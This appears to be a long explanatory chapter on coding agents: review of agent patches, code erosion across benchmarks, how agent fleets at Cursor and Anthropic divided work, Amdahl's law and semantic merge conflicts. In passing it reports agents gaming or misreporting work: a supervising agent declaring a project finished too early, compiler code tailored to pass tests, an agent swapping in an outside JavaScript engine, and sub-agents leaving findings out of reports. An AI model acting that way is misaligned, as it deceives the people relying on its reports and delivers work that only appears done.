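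In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the information they gave reviewers instead of the reviewers' effort. They had older or smaller models review patches by GPT-5.4. One patch was meant to make Django reject any value other than true or false for one search option. It checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1. A reviewer who only reads the patch can easily miss this, but one who tries the value 1 will see it.

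In one sample, the smallest reviewer model saw only the patches and accepted all nine of those that left out required behaviour. Adding an organised list of requirements and possible omissions, which nobody had checked, made reviewers reject more patches without making them more accurate. With this list, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches in the same sample of tasks, but also 86% of the acceptable ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly found that models often reject correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

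When Guo and colleagues also gave the reviewers the results of the official tests, two of the six judged all 122 remaining patches correctly. This is an upper bound, because the same tests defined which patches were correct, so the reviewers mainly had to read the answer from the results. It still shows that even an old model can review a strong agent's work when it is given the results of a decisive check.

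A reviewer can get much of this benefit by reading the tests, even if it cannot run them. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 predicted with 93% accuracy whether patches would pass tests that it could read but not execute. Good tests specify what the code should do in particular cases, which a general description often does not.

Having the reviewer write the tests is a much weaker substitute. Guo and colleagues generated tests from the task and kept only those that failed on the old code, because failing there showed that a test checked something the patch was supposed to change. They also ran automatic checks for errors the patch had introduced. Most of the wrongful rejections came from cases where these checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to decide by itself.

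| What the reviewer had | Reviewer | Wrong code rejected | Correct code rejected |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Specification, code and tools (Cuadron and Gupta) | Opus 5.5 | 23% | 8% |
| Bug report, code and tools (Shen and colleagues) | Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% |
| Generated tests and automatic checks (Guo and colleagues) | An older or smaller model | 76% | 66% |
| Official test results (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0% |

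The rows come from different tasks and models, so only the large differences are informative. Generated tests can also reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta found that when four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of the suites. The other suites presumably tested for details that the specification left open.

Someone who knows what the customer wants therefore has to supply at least a few of the answers. For the printable catalogue, it would be enough to add one line to the request saying that 21 products must take up three pages, with one product on the last. The agent's own test would have passed with two pages, but a reviewer that tries this example will find the missing product and the error in `page_count` that caused it.

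## How code changes when agents keep extending it

A program can pass every test and still become harder to change. Programmers judge how hard a program is to change by how long its functions are, how many cases each one handles, and how much code is duplicated.

### A filter that grows over three requests

Suppose the shop's developer asks for a price filter, later for a weight filter, and later still for a rating filter. After the third request, the agent's code might look like this:

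```
def matches(product, query):
    # request 1
    if query.min_price and product.price < query.min_price:
        return False
    if query.max_price and product.price > query.max_price:
        return False
    # request 2
    if query.min_weight and product.weight < query.min_weight:
        return False
    if query.max_weight and product.weight > query.max_weight:
        return False
    # request 3
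    if query.min_rating and product.rating < query.min_rating:
        return False
    if query.max_rating and product.rating > query.max_rating:
        return False
    return True
```

All three filters work. But anyone who later wants them to skip products with missing data has to edit six conditions.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, define two measures of this kind of decline. Structural erosion is based on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. If every `if` and every `and` counts as a decision, `matches` has a complexity of 5 after the first request, 9 after the second and 13 after the third. Each function *f* has a mass that also depends on its lines of code (SLOC):

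mass(f) = CC(f) · √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 / mass of all functions

Not counting comments, the mass of `matches` grows from 12 to 28 to 49. If the shop's other functions are all simple and have a combined mass of 50, erosion is zero after the first two requests and 0.49 after the third.

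Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines

A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. If the duplicate detector treats each four-line block as a unit, none of the function's lines count as duplicates after the first request, but 12 of 14 do after the third.

A better-organised version has a complexity of 3:

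```
def matches(product, query):
    for field in ("price", "weight", "rating"):
        low, high = query.limits(field)
        if not low <= getattr(product, field) <= high:
            return False
    return True
```

Here `limits` returns zero and infinity when the customer sets no limit. A fourth filter would add one word.

Neither measure fully captures code quality. Moving each block of the first version into its own function would bring erosion back to zero without removing any repetition. Repetition can also be deliberate. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 0.45 because it keeps a separate file for each type of model.

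### What SlopCodeBench found

The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. It then has to add, in order, support for two more languages, search by code structure, automatic fixes, and support for another three languages. An agent that writes its Python handling into the main search function has to rework that code at the second and fifth checkpoints, when the new languages are added.

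At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new conversation with a new specification and its existing code, but it never sees the tests. The specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to structure the code.

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 28.1% of the 196 checkpoints when only the new tests counted, and 14.8% when all earlier tests also had to pass. The rates are low partly because the hidden tests include edge cases that the agent has to infer.

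Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories. On average, agent code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code. Erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in agent code as between the sampled versions of the human projects. But the agents started with an empty folder, while many of the human projects were mature, so some of the faster growth may be normal for a young program. Having people solve the same 36 problems would be a fairer comparison.

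Better prompts improved the initial code. With a prompt that listed habits to avoid, such as very large functions and long chains of conditions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But the code usually kept declining at about the same rate, and only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish. GPT-5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints (18 instead of 29), though GPT-5.3-Codex passed as many as before.

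Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the public leaderboard, includes newer models. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons.

| Code | Checkpoints passed, including earlier tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Human repositories | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
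| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

Verbosity has fallen a lot, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting is now below the human average. Erosion has not improved in the same way. Opus 5.5 produced less erosion at higher effort, but it cost four times as much and did not pass more checkpoints. The leaderboard gives only averages over whole runs, so we can't tell from it whether the decline from one checkpoint to the next has slowed. The verbosity scores may also not be fully comparable with earlier ones, because the site now lists 205 rules.

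### Why agents add instead of reorganising

An agent usually reads only part of a project before it makes a change. If it does not find an existing function that does the job, it writes another. Even when it finds one, copying is often the safest way to pass the current tests. Adding a separate block for the weight filter is unlikely to break the price filter, but merging their code could. Duplicated code does not make tests fail, so training that rewards passing tests would not discourage it.

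The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. In SlopCodeBench, duplication grew by 96% over a run while the density of other wasteful patterns barely changed, so agents were mainly repeating code. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes the same habit of copying code instead of refactoring it (reorganising it without changing what it does). The prompt experiment suggests that incentives matter, since the same models wrote much better-structured code when asked to.

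According to Orlanski, Opus 4.6 copied code and let it sprawl, while GPT-5.3-Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both produced oversized functions.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' solutions with the developers' own code. On tasks the agents solved, all 20 models changed fewer lines than the developers did. Most followed formatting and naming conventions better than the developers, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index, an older measure that takes complexity into account. The researchers conclude that agents make the smallest change that satisfies the immediate request. However, their prompt told the coding agent to make only necessary changes, so the agents were partly doing as instructed.

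### Maintaining existing projects

SlopCodeBench has agents build programs from scratch, but most software work extends existing code. SWE-CI uses 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent looks at which of the later version's tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. The benchmark barred the second agent from running any tests, which made regressions more likely than in ordinary use.

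Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, used larger units of work. They grouped the histories of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development that changes 27 files on average. The score for a milestone combines recall, the share of the required new tests that pass, with precision, the share of changed test results that are improvements:

score = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

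For example, an agent that makes 8 of 10 required tests pass but breaks 8 others has a recall of 0.8, a precision of about 0.5 and a score of about 0.6.

When agents started each milestone from the developers' code, they scored over 80%. When they built on their own earlier work, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 38%. Recall grew steadily as the projects went on, while precision levelled off. The agents could still add features, but they broke existing ones faster than they repaired them.

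Among models from the same company, those that read and searched the code more tended to score higher. This fits the idea that agents see too little of a project, although stronger models may both search more and write better code, without one causing the other. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Whether poor structure makes the next task fail

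In BOBA-BENCH, agent code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a base to build on as human code. Most of the apparent conflict with the results above goes away when wrong answers are separated from poor structure.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this question with 100 sequences of three changes to real Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code.

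In about two thirds of cases, the agents' own code already failed tests from earlier changes. When it passed all of those tests and did not already solve the next task, agents scored 2.7 points higher on it than on the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall loss from building on their own code therefore came mainly from errors already in it. The drop in SWE-Milestone probably has much the same cause, since its agents were also building on their own regressions.

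Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agents often did worse when building on agent-written code, even when that code had passed its tests. They removed functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to resolve a real issue on top of either the rewritten code or the original. Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

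Part of the gap came from small changes in behaviour that the tests had missed, such as returning an empty value where the original raised an error. When agent code contained such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.8 times as high. These changes are closer to undetected mistakes than to poor structure, and the complexity and length of the rewritten code did not explain the gap. A model that reviewed the failed cases traced only a fifth of them to these changes.

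SlopCodeBench's own data also suggest that erosion does little immediate harm. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02), while program length had a stronger one (−0.21). Erosion was somewhat more closely correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17), but length was again the better predictor (0.50).

The studies also cover different situations. *SWE-Chain* (2026) describes SlopCodeBench as closer to building a new repository than to maintaining a mature one. In a mature project, an agent can follow a structure people have already worked out. The studies that tested agent-written code as a starting point for further changes covered short histories: one earlier change in the study by Patel, Hou and colleagues, at most two in the one by Pan and colleagues, and 4 to 14 in BOBA-BENCH.

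Over about a dozen changes, undetected errors seem to do far more harm to the next agent than poor structure does. It is an open question whether this still holds after several hundred changes. The comparisons also measure only how well agents cope, and poor structure may be a much bigger problem for a person who has to understand a 240-line function.

### Clean-up passes

A clean-up pass is a separate job in which an agent only refactors existing code. SlopCodeBench tested something similar with a prompt that told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. The prompt lowered erosion for all three models that used it, from 0.49 to 0.29 for GPT-5.5, but all three also passed fewer checkpoints. The prompt that only listed bad habits reduced erosion more, so the refactoring step may have contributed little. The same agent also did everything in one session, so the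 result is weak evidence about how a separate clean-up agent would perform.

Refactoring is also risky. In the experiment by Patel, Hou and colleagues, agents using four models from 2025 and early 2026 completed 49–57% of refactoring tasks on human-written code and 40–51% on agent-written code, depending on the model. Three of the four models did worse on agent-written code, which is what a clean-up agent in a long loop would be working on.

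Small clean-ups, like the one that Dex's team merges each morning, are easier to check. For the shop, a sensible job would be to replace the three blocks in `matches` with the loop and change nothing else. The developer can find such functions with Radon, a free tool that measures complexity in Python code:

```
radon cc -s -n C shop/
```

This lists every function with a complexity above 10. The tests for all three filters should pass before and after the clean-up, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The tests should include a product with no rating and a search with no upper price limit, because refactoring can easily change how code handles such cases.

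## How a fleet divides work and what its members do not know

An agent working alone can search the project for code from earlier sessions. In a fleet, the code an agent needs may not exist yet because another agent is still writing it. Unless someone tells the agent about that work, it will probably write its own version.

### From brief to summary

Suppose the shop's developer asks for discount codes, and an orchestrator gives the checkout to one sub-agent and the confirmation email to another. Delegation takes four steps:

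1. The orchestrator reads enough of the project to divide the job and writes a brief for each sub-agent.
2. Each sub-agent starts a new conversation that contains only its brief and the project's standing instructions.
3. It works until it considers its part finished.
4. It sends the orchestrator a summary, and the rest of its conversation stays behind.

If the checkout agent reads 60,000 tokens of code and test output and reports in 500, it adds less than 1% of that amount to the orchestrator's context window.

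But a brief can leave out something the sub-agents need. Suppose neither brief specifies how to round, and a customer buys three mugs at $3.33 each with 10% off. The checkout agent's code takes the discount off the total, rounds once and charges $8.99. The email agent's code discounts and rounds the price of each mug, so the email shows $9.00. Both methods are reasonable, and neither agent can tell that the other chose differently.

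*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, makes the same point with an example in which two sub-agents build a version of Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. Copying the original request into both briefs is not enough, because earlier conversation and tool results also affect what the request means. Even if both agents had that context, they could not see each other's work and might choose clashing styles. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of an agent's work, and warns that every action involves unstated decisions.

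Information also gets lost when a sub-agent reports back to the orchestrator. A report such as "Discount codes work at checkout, all 14 tests pass" leaves out the rounding rule and the reason for it. It also gives no evidence, so the orchestrator cannot tell whether any test covers an order with two codes. If the sub-agent found that refunds still use the old total but left this out of its report because it considered it outside its job, no other agent will find out.

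Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that in early versions of a product that searches the web, the lead agent sometimes gave its sub-agents vague briefs. When told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others did the same work on current supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

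A brief for code should also include any decision that affects more than one sub-agent. For the confirmation email, it might read:

```
Task: show the discounted total in the confirmation email.
Decided: take the discount off the order total, then round once,
         because the payment provider does the same.
Use: order_total() in checkout/total.py. Do not calculate it again.
Change only: files in email/
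Report: what you changed, any decision this brief did not settle,
        problems you saw elsewhere, and the output of the tests.
```

The orchestrator has to write `order_total` before it starts either sub-agent, which delays both of them but means they both round the same way. The reason in the second line also helps, because an agent given only the rule may change it to make a failing test pass.

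Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a standard theorem to show the limits of such messages. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in one agent's context, and *M* a message written from *C*. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. An agent that made perfect use of *C* would therefore do at least as well as one that had only *M*.

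Real agents don't make perfect use of a crowded context, and Tran and Kiela point out that a well-chosen message can then work better than the full text. The theorem also doesn't cover new information, such as the contents of files that a sub-agent read but the orchestrator never opened.

### Cursor's equal agents

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried to coordinate large fleets. In the first design, all agents had equal status and shared one file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time.

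Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or crashed while holding it, and some changed the file without acquiring it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor then tried optimistic writes. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a whole feature, and the fleet kept working for long periods without making progress.

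The third design had separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without talking to other workers. At the end of every cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. A fleet of planners and workers ran for close to a week and wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code.

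*Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account by Lin, shows that Cursor kept changing this design. Each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker. Cursor removed the judge and let one agent both plan and supervise, but that agent had too many jobs. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early. Cursor also dropped the integrator, an agent that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

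In the final design, planners write no code, and they split their area further when it is too large. Each worker has its own copy of the repository. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a message describing what it did, along with any concerns, findings and departures from the task. The message keeps some of what an ordinary summary would leave out.

Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be correct. Under that rule, one small error could halt the whole fleet, and many agents would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. Lin reports that without the rule, the error rate stayed low and steady. The code still needs a final round of repairs before release.

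### The browser seen from outside

The first outside reactions to the browser were sceptical. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), which shares its title with Lin's post, reports that the project was failing its continuous integration checks and had no build instructions. Cursor soon fixed this, and Willison built the browser and opened two websites. The pages were legible and mostly correct, but the Google home page had badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them.

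Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, and that most commits caused no merge conflicts because the planners had divided the work well. JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building the part that runs it.

Another agent knew that the fleet's own program for running JavaScript wasn't ready, so it added an existing one, QuickJS, so that it could keep working. This undermined the aim of building a browser from scratch, but Lin had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. In a later run, Cursor listed the libraries that agents must not use.

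### The same company rebuilds SQLite

Later in 2026, Cursor had its old and new fleets each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual, as Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The agents had no internet access and did not know that Cursor would grade them with SQLite's own test suite.

Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours, the new fleet passed 73–85% of the tests, depending on the combination, and the old one 11–77%. The new fleet eventually passed every test with all four. The two runs with Grok 4.5 show how differently the fleets worked:

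| | Old fleet | New fleet |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the code | 54 | 9 |

The old fleet's 54 packages included three for SQL, the database query language. Planners that did not know about each other had designed the same thing in different ways, which Lin calls "split-brain design".

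In the new fleet, planners make the design decisions before they delegate, and no two branches of the plan may decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents. Code that relies on a decision includes a reference to the document that records it, and the compiler checks that reference. If the decision later changes, the agents can find the code it affects. The harness also gives every new agent a short guide that the agents maintain.

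Less duplication made the program much smaller. When Claude Fable 5 planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, both fleets eventually passed the whole suite, but the old fleet's program had 64,305 lines of code and the new fleet's had 9,908.

Cursor changed many things at once, including its version control system and its reviews, so the comparison cannot show which changes helped. It also provides little evidence about whether the job needed a fleet, because Cursor ran two models alone on the same job but graded those runs only informally.

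Using GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, while using Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Workers accounted for $9,373 of the first bill and $411 of the second. A cheap model can apparently do most of the work if the planner has already settled the difficult questions.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes a fleet with no orchestrator. Carlini ran 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each in a loop much like Ralph and with its own copy of the repository.

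An agent claimed a task by adding a text file such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt` to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim file. The loop then started a new session.

These agents were also equals and used locks, but they made good progress. One likely reason is that each lock covered a single task, whereas Cursor's agents all had to lock the same file. The compiler work was also easy to divide, because hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons and each agent could pick one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent moved on to a different open-source program that the compiler could not yet handle.

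The fleet then got stuck compiling the Linux kernel. Because this is one giant task, all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than a single agent.

Carlini divided the task with the help of GCC, an established C compiler:

```
compile a random part of the kernel with the new compiler
compile all other files with GCC
if the kernel works: the bug is not in the random part
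if it fails: move some of those files to GCC and try again
```

An agent that halves the number of suspect files each round can find one bad file among 1,024 in ten rounds. Agents could then look for different bugs in different files. Some files failed only when combined with another file, so finding those pairs took a further search.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, though for one family it still relies on GCC for a small part of the start-up code. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. Towards the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added stricter continuous integration.

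Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation", similar to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He also found design choices that seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. *SpecBench* found the same weakness in single agents, so the weakness probably has more to do with the tests than with the fleet.

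### How much faster a fleet can be

The kernel is an extreme case of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a share *s* of the work is serial, meaning that it cannot run in parallel, and *n* agents divide the rest evenly, they finish at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one agent. With 10% serial work, 16 agents are at most 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4 times as fast, and 64 agents 8.8 times. No number of agents can be more than ten times as fast.

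| Serial share of the work | 16 agents | 64 agents | Unlimited agents |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 5% | 9.1 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

For the discount codes, the serial part includes reading the project, choosing the rounding rule, writing `order_total` and checking the finished feature. Reducing this part can help more than adding agents. For example, 16 agents finish sooner when 5% of the work is serial than 64 agents do when 10% is serial. In Cursor's first fleet, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three would, as if 30–47% of the work were serial.

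Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on speedup because it assumes that the parallel work divides equally and that coordination takes no time. In practice, a fleet may have to wait for its slowest member. Agents also compete for hardware, and when hundreds of Cursor's agents compiled code at once, the disk became the bottleneck. If every agent may need to consult every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 120 for 16 agents and 2,016 for 64.

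Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had fleets of 1 to 32 agents build web applications to find the best fleet size. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. This is weak evidence for using eight, because total token use rose with every increase in fleet size, and token use per agent does not measure speed or quality.

### The argument over using many agents

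Yan and Anthropic published their posts a day apart in June 2025. Yan advised using one agent that does everything in sequence, while Anthropic was promoting a product with many agents. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone.

But the two companies mostly agreed about code. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other. Sub-agents that search the web only read, so their decisions can't clash in a finished product the way two rounding rules can. Yan noted that Claude Code's sub-agents at the time usually answered questions and did not write code.

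Also in 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) summarises them in three groups: faults in the specification, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. The brief on the semiconductor shortage belongs in the first group, the three SQL packages in the second, and the agent that declared the browser finished too early in the third. MAST is older than today's models, so it is now more useful as a checklist than as a guide to how often each failure happens.

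Anthropic's result also does not show whether multiple agents did better because they divided the work or because they used more tokens. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used four times as many. On a public web-search test, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and four kinds of team the same computing budget. Teams did 57–81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at the same time. They did 39–70% worse at a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the last.

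On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, teams of agents did 2–15% worse than single agents. The best kind of team solved 51.1% and single agents solved 52.2%, but each model attempted only 20 bugs, so differences this small mean little. Fixing a bug usually takes a few lines in one place, which leaves little work to divide.

Other studies that gave teams and single agents equal budgets mostly found small differences. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts, except when the budget was too small for any useful reasoning. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no reliable difference when both made the same number of model calls. *CodeTeam* (2026) had agents write whole repositories. With equal computing time, the team's code passed 48.3% of the tests and a single agent's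 code passed 45.8%, but neither completed any repository.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports the clearest result in favour of teams. It used Claude Opus 5.5, both as a team and as a single agent, to speed up software for an AMD chip. After each had spent $300, the team's version ran 2.13 times as fast as the original, and the single agent's ran 1.65 times as fast. Optimisation suits a team because agents can try different ideas separately and time the results to see which one works. But on a second optimisation task, the team and the single agent had close results at equal cost.

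Agents tend to do worse when they are forced to divide closely connected work. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time when each agent built one of two related features, about half as often as a single agent that built both. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. On two sets of paired requests, an orchestrator that had to delegate completed 58% and 77%, while a single agent completed 62% and 86%.

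### Why sub-agents sometimes help

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) has the most useful comparison for current coding agents. Codex built whole programs, either alone or with permission to start up to 20 sub-agents. On randomly chosen tasks, using sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

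On one of the benchmarks, the gain was larger for hard tasks. Agents there could run the original program and compare its output with their own. The results for one such task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, suggest where the gain came from:

| Hidden tests passed on atlas | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| :- | -: | -: |
| One agent | 47% | 88% |
| One agent, told to try out the original program first | 75% | – |
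| With sub-agents | 77% | 90% |

Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped as soon as its own checks passed. When given a short instruction to record the original program's behavior and check all of it before finishing, it did nearly as well as it did with sub-agents, at a fraction of the cost. Most of the sub-agents' benefit on this task seems to have come from extra checking. GPT-6.1 Sol works longer before it stops, so sub-agents add little.

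Lyu and colleagues found a second cause when they kept agents working on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours. A single agent in one long conversation kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. When they instead handed its code to a series of new sessions, early progress was faster on all three tasks. Sub-agents also begin with an empty conversation, so a loop with fresh starts gives some of the same benefit without a fleet. Lin suspects that Cursor's fleets work mainly because each agent's context contains only what it needs, and less because the agents work in parallel.

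The third likely cause is code structure. Runs with sub-agents produced more files and shorter functions. The fleet did clearly better, even at equal cost, on a task where the single agent put almost everything in one file. The gap was small or reversed where the single agent divided its code into modules. This link is tentative, since it rests on only three tasks, chosen because a single agent had done badly on them.

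How a team spends its budget can matter more than its size. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that a team of 17 agents using different models came within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents and cost 70% less. Cursor's cheapest SQLite run saved money in much the same way.

### Cognition's later position

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents at once, though in a limited way. Yan (2026) says in *Multi-Agents* that such systems work best when only one agent writes code and the others advise or review. Cognition's reviewer starts without the coding agent's conversation and finds an average of two bugs per pull request. Yan does not say how many of the reviewer's warnings are false. False warnings were a serious problem for the reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta tested.

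Cognition also has a manager agent that splits large jobs among other agents. At first it gave overly detailed instructions about code it did not know well, and it assumed that the other agents had information they lacked. Agents also didn't pass on discoveries that affected others' work unless Cognition set this up. Yan still considers unstructured groups of agents "mostly a distraction", and points out that the browser and the compiler had a simple way to check success, which most software lacks.

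One agent is probably better for the discount code work, because it has only a few parts and they share a rounding rule. A fleet would make more sense if the shop had to move 200 page templates to a new layout system and each template had its own test. One agent could convert the first two or three templates and record every decision that came up in the brief for the agents converting the rest.

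## Changes that work alone and fail together

When the agents in a fleet finish, their changes still have to be combined. Each agent has tested only its own copy of the code, so nobody has yet run the combined program.

Git merges two branches by comparing each with their common ancestor, the latest commit that both contain. If only one branch changed a line, Git keeps that change. A textual conflict occurs when the branches make overlapping edits, or when one edits a file that the other deleted. Resolving these conflicts takes time, but Git does report them.

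A semantic conflict is two changes that merge cleanly and work alone but fail together. Git cannot detect these conflicts because it compares text and does not run the code. A compiler catches some of them. Suppose one agent adds a required parameter to a function, and another writes a new call that omits it. In a language such as Rust, the merged program will not compile. In Python, the error appears only when the program reaches that call.

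### A clean merge and a wrong price

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example that could easily happen in the online shop. One agent speeds up the site by keeping prices in a cache, a copy in memory that is faster to read than the database. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that changes many prices at once. With the names adapted to the shop, the merged code looks like this:

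```
cache = {}

def get_price(product):              # first agent
    if product not in cache:
        cache[product] = db[product]
    return cache[product]

def update_price(product, price):    # first agent
    db[product] = price
    cache.pop(product, None)         # forget the old price

def bulk_update(prices):             # second agent
    db.update(prices)
```

The two agents edited different parts of the file, so Git merges them without complaint. The shop then charges the wrong price:

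1. A customer looks at a lamp that costs $100. `get_price` reads the database and stores 100 in the cache.
2. The shop starts a sale, and `bulk_update` writes 80 to the database.
3. The next customer looks at the lamp. `get_price` finds 100 in the cache and returns it.

Either change would be correct alone. With only `bulk_update`, every customer would see the database price, and with only the cache, every price change would go through `update_price`. The first agent introduced a rule that any code changing a price must also clear the cached copy, but the second agent started from the old code, which had no such rule.

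### How often Git reports a conflict

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, measured textual conflicts between agents working on the same open-source projects. Of 33,596 pull requests by five agent products, 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. The researchers picked one pair of pull requests that had been open together from each of 747 repositories and had Git merge the two branches. They could test 716 of the pairs.

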